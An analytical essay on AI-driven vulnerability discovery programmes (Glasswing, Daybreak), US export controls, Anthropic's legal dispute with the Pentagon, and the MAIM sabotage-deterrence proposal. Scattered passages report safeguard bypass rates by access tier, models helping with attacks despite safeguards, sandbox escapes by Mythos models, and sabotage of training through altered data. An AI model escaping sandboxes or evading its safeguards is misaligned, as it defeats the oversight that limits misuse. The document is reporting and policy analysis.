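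Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it publicly. Anthropic gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search for flaws in their own software and in shared code. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

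OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. It began with a wider circle of users because OpenAI thought it wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to a statement quoted by CyberScoop. However, OpenAI reserved its most capable security model for specialised work under controlled conditions. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. Local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers can apply.

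Both companies are mostly giving away use of their own products, which probably costs them less than the stated value and may win them customers. The stated value is therefore hard to compare with the money donors spend on drones.

By October the two programmes had become more alike. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the company's own test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 at the level meant for defensive work and none at the level meant for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34. Protection at that level therefore depends almost entirely on whether the vetting keeps out impostors.

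### What they found and what they repaired

Anthropic claims that its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, and that its own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. It has rated more than 33,000 of these flaws as serious. The company surveyed only some of its partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. These figures count discoveries, and far fewer repairs have been publicly recorded.

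Most of that record concerns open-source software. Openwall (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for May. The November figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which the security vendor VulnCheck analysed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the results of the company's work with the security firm Trail of Bits on 65 open-source projects.

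| What the count covers | Flaws | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported to maintainers by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, all findings by 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, published entries by 2 November, without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |

The lowest percentage is unfair to Anthropic, because most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody has checked yet. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 by hand in early October. The ledger also omits some repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. OpenAI's higher rate comes from its own unaudited count of patches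 that maintainers accepted, and one patch may not correspond to one flaw.

The ledger also leaves out companies' own products, whose flaws seem to get fixed faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla pays engineers to fix Firefox, while many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers with little time. Some of these maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

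False alarms add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic says 94 per cent of its findings are real, but that figure covers only findings that somebody has checked, and the company now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Much of the checking has therefore moved from a company with billions in revenue to volunteers. At launch, Anthropic's credits for using the model were worth 25 times its donations to open-source groups, although people who could confirm and fix the flaws it found were already in short supply.

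### What a head start is worth

A defender with early access to a model can find a flaw, write a repair and get users to install it before attackers have one that could find the same flaw. The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly repairs follow.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On short security tasks, the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

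Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. A lead of four months, or 120 days, allows two halvings and leaves 25 per cent of the flaws open. Seven months allow three and a half, which leaves about 9 per cent. The result changes a great deal with the speed of repair:

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
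|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 1% |
| 60 days | 25% | 9% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% |
| One year | 80% | 67% |

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average covers only the 75 flaws they had patched out of the 530 it had reported to them, so it is weak evidence about the rest. The ledger suggests a far slower pace. On 8 September it held about 2,300 published entries that were not fixed, withdrawn or duplicates. If that number had halved every 60 days, more than 1,000 of them would have been closed by 2 November, but Anthropic recorded only 15 new fixes. It updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and other people may already have repaired some of the flaws it marks as duplicates. Even so, a halving time of 60 days looks optimistic for open-source software.

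A small share of open flaws can still leave an organisation exposed, because an intruder may need only one. If a company's systems had 20 serious flaws and each has a 9 per cent chance of remaining open, the chance that at least one remains open is about 85 per cent. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because firewalls and monitoring can stop an intruder who gets through a flaw. The calculation also assumes that users install repairs as soon as they exist, which many don't.

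AISI lists several limits to its estimate. It compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the large jump in ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April, so the lag may not predict how soon an open model will match those two. It did not try especially hard to get the best results from the open models, so it probably understates their ability slightly. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the evidence from longer attacks is weaker because there were few of them. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was well below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 nevertheless beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder reports.

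An intelligence service doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model if it can get past a company's safeguards, pose as a legitimate security firm or steal a closed model. GTG-1002, for example, used a closed commercial product. The four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models is a better guide to when criminals and weaker states will catch up than to how long defenders have against a capable state. By the time those groups catch up, an attack may be cheap. In AISI's test, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

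### The export controls of June 2026

The American government moved from voluntary cooperation to a binding order within ten days. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that an executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework in which government and industry would evaluate frontier models together. On 9 June Anthropic released two models: Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, for the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model.

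American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, as Kahn (2026) reported that night.

The department worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). A ban by nationality was a blunt response, because Americans could bypass the same safeguards and a group like GTG-1002 would be unlikely to give its real nationality. The ban also shut out foreign hospitals and power companies that wanted the models for defence.

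Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits additional safeguards, but Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk that the models might be diverted to forbidden users. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. This was close to the defender-first release that the companies had devised themselves, except that the government had a say in who counted as a defender.

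The interruption probably did little damage to software repair, since the backlog was already due to a shortage of people rather than models. Its effect on other governments may last longer. They learned that a ministry or bank relying on an American model for its defence could lose it overnight if Washington ordered it. This gives even governments friendly to the United States a reason to build or buy a model elsewhere. The Defense Department had already shown that Anthropic could not count on its own government's support when it designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use.

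### Shared repairs and private stockpiles

A repair to open-source software protects a Chinese ministry as well as an American bank. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and several in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The maintainers of both systems have fixed these flaws. Any intelligence service that had been using one of them, including an American one, lost it. In Richardson's terms, a programme that makes such repairs could calm both sides.

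Anthropic controls who may use the model, and all eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic has discussed the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with American officials, and argued at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Chinese planners could reasonably conclude that China needs an equally capable model, if only to find the flaws in Chinese systems first. The ability to find such flaws might also be used to sabotage a rival's AI project.

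Anthropic also holds more than 30,000 unpublished findings. Many will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, and the company keeps them private so that maintainers can fix flaws before they become public. But a secret list of unrepaired flaws is useful for attacks, and no foreign government can verify how Anthropic will use it or whether an intelligence service has already stolen a copy. Faster repair would protect users and make the list less dangerous.

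It is harder to show that Glasswing caused anyone to build a competing model. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon to be a response. GLM-5.2 followed in June, but its developer had ordinary commercial reasons to improve it, and Chinese open-weight models were improving before Glasswing began. Daybreak looks more like a response to a competitor, and in that case the rivalry brought defenders more help. Anthropic has also kept improving its own models. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company released Mythos 5.2 on 10 November and described it as better at finding flaws. A stronger model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders may start a new search before they have repaired what the last one found.

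Some security experts think that both the danger and the benefit are exaggerated. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that almost nothing had been patched and that the company withholds the details needed to check its claims. If other models are as good, attackers already have much of the capability, and restricting Mythos gains less time than AISI's estimate suggests. VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But the number would also be low if early repair had worked, and spies who exploit a flaw may go unnoticed for years.

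Defenders have gained most where the software's owner could fix flaws quickly, as Mozilla did. In open-source software, flaws have so far been found much faster than maintainers can fix them, and spending more on models would widen the gap. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would still have been worse, because attackers could have searched the same code before maintainers had fixed the few hundred flaws they have fixed since. OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits suggests a better use of the money. Experts there checked the findings and tested the patches before sending them to maintainers, who accepted 458 of 661.

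## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws, but it had far less control over what the American armed forces did with Claude. In February 2026 it refused to let them use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. Earlier attempts by Google and Microsoft to limit military use of their technology had little lasting effect on the armed forces.

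### Google and Microsoft

Google's Project Maven contract was to classify objects in images, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Thousands of employees protested that the work would help drones kill people, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Palantir took over the work. Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 and accepted a new Pentagon contract five months later.

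In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued to sell other services to the Israeli military. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft said it does not read its customers' content, so it had depended on journalists to learn that a customer might be breaking its terms.

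### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO (2025)). The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages, described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle (2026)). According to the article, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon and to forecast the dangers of their own future models, which made them advisers to the armed forces as well as suppliers.

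Anthropic was working with the government before these contracts, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which its terms for ordinary customers did not, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

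In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

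Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

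### A veto or a refusal?

The Pentagon's main argument was about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, and neither has given a software company a say in how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, an AI supplier's objection to a lawful operation should carry no more weight than a truck maker's.

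Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, added a practical worry that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. He said the company's negotiators had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to either rule. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

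Neither episode shows that Anthropic would have disrupted an operation. The calls were part of an offer to relax rules that would otherwise have allowed no exceptions. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation the executive asked about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that operation. Still, a commander had some reason for concern, because a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare" needs interpretation, and the company that wrote it might read it more broadly than the customer expected.

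Anthropic based its exception for weapons on reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that the company proposed the limits because it knew how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Harris and Cho quote Anthropic's view that "today's frontier AI models" are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Any manufacturer might give such a warning about its product, and better models could make it unnecessary.

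The surveillance exception was based on a different concern, that Claude would be effective at surveillance. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these records into profiles of millions of people, which human analysts could not do. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this. If so, the practice might be legal, in which case a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not prevent it.

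Supporters of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should fill any gap in the law and that a company has no mandate to do so. That is a good argument against letting a company decide what the government may do, but a weaker one for making the company take part. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that many others were available. Because competitors were ready to take over, Anthropic could not veto an operation by refusing its own services.

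Anthropic also had no way to enforce its exceptions. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The exceptions worked only if the Pentagon respected them or somebody reported a breach, as journalists had done with Microsoft's rules. This undermines Michael's fear of sabotage, but also means the exceptions protected Americans less than the public argument suggested.

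### From the ultimatum to the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the departments of Health and Veterans Affairs, soon cut off access to Claude. The war against Iran began the day after Trump's order.

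Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March under two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018. His main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who called Anthropic a hostile party that could hide backdoors in its model. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It seems unlikely that he would have been so eager to sign if he feared sabotage. The designation looks more like an attempt to put pressure on Anthropic in the negotiation, or to punish it for negotiating in public.

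The Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that the department instead chose a rarely used statute over ordinary procurement channels. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 law. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than the danger of judges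 managing military procurement during a war. After that ruling, the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the 2018 law but not under the 2010 law.

### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
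| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Disputed verb | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation void | Designation stands |

The disagreement stems largely from the wording of the laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed it to protect military networks from attack through their suppliers, and the Pentagon's first instructions on it mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. The 2018 law has a similar list but applies to any person and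 ends with "otherwise manipulate". The majority in Washington read that phrase to include a supplier that shapes its product for honest reasons. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that its motive was irrelevant.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deception. Her reading has the practical advantage of not covering every AI developer. Under the majority's reading, every developer already meets the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they all shape how their models behave through training. The law also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do. But the majority let Hegseth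 choose what it called a "clean break" without first examining how each contractor used Claude.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether, by this reasoning, a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off a customer that did not pay.

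The courts also drew different conclusions from the government's evidence. By the summer the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model after it was deployed. Judge Lin concluded that Claude was therefore no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The majority in Washington focused on future models, which the Pentagon would eventually need and Anthropic would train. The judges had already raised unpredictability at the hearing in May, when Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models.

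The judges disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the two laws cannot explain why. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She relied on Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and on Michael's statement that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same usage limits had caused no alarm for two years. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, and held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term.

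Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the term and criticised the government, so its timing supports either account. The scope of the measures is better evidence. A disagreement over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the president barred the Department of Veterans Affairs from using it or why Hegseth forbade military suppliers to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Judge Lin considered those broader orders, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain.

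### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

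Courts grant few such requests, but this one has better prospects than most because a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California support it. Morse (2026) points out in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and expects it to hear this case too. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

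For now, contractors have to work out for themselves how far the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude reaches. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some may have to identify and report any use of Claude in their government work, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. Steptoe, another law firm, noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database. The Pentagon must do this before it can apply the exclusion broadly, but a cautious company might drop Claude anyway.

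### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, the two principles Anthropic had insisted on. However, the text OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The weapons clause therefore mainly repeats a rule the Pentagon had already set for itself.

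OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, which would keep them off drones and missiles that have to work without a connection. The company can enforce this restriction, unlike a promise about lawful use. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons that remain in contact with it. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken over Anthropic's customer.

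Records published in September 2026 raise further doubts about what OpenAI agreed to. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports a contract amendment that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed version omits it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was final but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

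Until the Pentagon releases the signed version, outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a lower refusal rate. That is not sinister in itself, because commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, and these refusals can frustrate legitimate military work. However, it would remove a safeguard that works even when the company does not know what its customer is doing, and the remaining safeguards would mostly be written rules.

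On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Her office complained in it that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about limits on use. By September the Pentagon had given The Intercept only OpenAI's contract for classified systems, so any limits that Google and the others obtained remain unknown. All eight probably accepted "any lawful use", given Hegseth's January order.

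Having eight suppliers makes it hard for any one company to restrain the government, because the Pentagon needs only one to agree to a particular use. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only 17 per cent of the time. Their decisions are not really independent, because each company has seen what happened to Anthropic. Judge Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

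### How long replacement took

The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war despite Anthropic's refusal and the collapse of talks, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 38 days of bombing that Klare counted all fell within the six-month phase-out. Anthropic did not try to stop this use. Its exceptions covered weapons that attack without human control, and officers still approved the strikes that Maven proposed.

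On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. He said it had moved the work on Maven "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, replacing Claude completely would take about seven months. Replacing it in Maven, the most important targeting system, took less time.

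Michael also said that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. He had a strong interest in saying so, and the Pentagon has published no comparison. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to features those systems lack, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference is weak evidence about the models themselves.

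The Pentagon will probably be harder to influence next time. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, and the department now buys from several suppliers. Anthropic had the most leverage when no other company could supply the classified networks. Using that leverage gave the Pentagon a reason to make sure no supplier would have it again.

### What refusal cost and gained

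Anthropic lost little revenue from the contract itself. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is at most about 0.7 per cent of revenue each year at the company's February 2026 annualised rate of $14 billion. Anthropic stood to lose far more from other customers. It told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could eliminate half or more of its revenue from defence-related clients and cost it billions in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work at the Food and Drug Administration.

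Growth elsewhere more than made up for this. Harris and Cho report that annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, more than three times the February figure. The refusal clearly attracted attention. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, and some users deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement. But a few days of downloads cannot account for $33 billion in extra annualised revenue, most of which probably came from companies that wanted a better model and would have bought it anyway. Judge Lin's injunction also helped by lifting Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings within a month.

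Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the company claims that the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, a figure no court has tested.

The following day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two exceptions in the court record. Anthropic's shares were already falling towards their offer price, so his remarks cannot have caused the whole decline. But public shareholders may be less willing than the founders were to tolerate a principle that provokes such attacks.

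The government also kept working with the company where it had no good substitute, so the company's technical lead seems to have protected it better than its contract did. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In June the government imposed export controls on the company's newest models, but lifted them after 18 days.

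### Could a Chinese company refuse?

Supporters of deterrence object that American companies' conditions bind only American forces. Chinese law gives companies much less room to set such conditions. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law, the state can requisition civilian resources and punish those who refuse. A company would struggle to challenge such a demand, because China's administrative courts do not hear cases about acts of state in national defence.

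Under these laws, a Chinese AI company can probably still avoid unwanted military work by not bidding for it. The intelligence law does not clearly oblige companies to build weapons, and the mobilisation powers are meant for emergencies. Chinese technology companies have also quietly resisted the state on commercial matters. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank.

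No leading Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused a military request, though outsiders might never hear of a private refusal. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators halted the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history at the time. Anthropic, by contrast, completed a record share offering while it was suing the US defence department, and it had won one of its two cases.

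Open-weight models make the legal contrast less important, because a usage policy cannot stop an army from using a model it has already downloaded. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Llama for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

After seven months, the objection that Anthropic's conditions would handicap American forces against China looks weak. The Pentagon kept using Claude until it had alternatives, and it now has more suppliers than before. For the same reason, the conditions did little to reassure Chinese planners, who could not see the contracts or check whether the Pentagon complied. An American court has since confirmed that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that insists on such terms.

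## Deterrence by sabotage, verification and signals of restraint

If a supplier's contract terms cannot reassure Chinese planners, those planners might threaten to sabotage American AI projects or demand technical proof of what the projects are doing. The United States could also try to reassure them by ensuring that it would lose out if it abused a lead in AI. Researchers have developed these three ideas mostly with governments in mind, although companies own most of the chips and data centres involved.

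### Why a rival's lead would alarm other states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. Eric Schmidt finances drones for Ukraine, so he has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation to expand domestic drone manufacturing, though not obviously in its proposal for sabotage.

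*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A laboratory might reach it by letting AI systems do AI research without human help. In the paper's example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

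A rival would have reason to fear the leader's AI whether or not the leader kept control of it. If the leader lost control, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it might learn to find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that made retaliation hopeless. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from lesser advantages, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact.

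Fear of a rising rival has led people to consider preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that governments consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

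### From espionage to missiles

MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage, in which intelligence agencies read a laboratory's internal messages and break into its employees' phones. Covert sabotage comes next. An insider might alter the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the laboratory may never discover the cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.

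If covert methods fail, a state could openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step would be missile strikes on the same targets, and the last would be wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also think even a determined state could not protect its project. No current defence can shield a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times longer and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

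*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the superpowers are already in this situation, but that it will remain stable only under certain conditions. Each side must know how the other would respond to particular actions, and that it is ready to do so. The paper recommends that states put large data centres far from cities and keep large stocks of chips away from reckless regimes. It also recommends that they agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and that they allow inspections so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

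Under MAIM, states can sabotage private programmes as easily as public ones, because sabotage does not require the owner's consent. The paper says that powerful corporations are financing several attempts to build superintelligence. A laboratory founded to offset another company's lead could therefore become a target for the same reason as that company. But a company cannot negotiate an escalation ladder with a foreign government or retaliate against one, and must rely on its own government for both.

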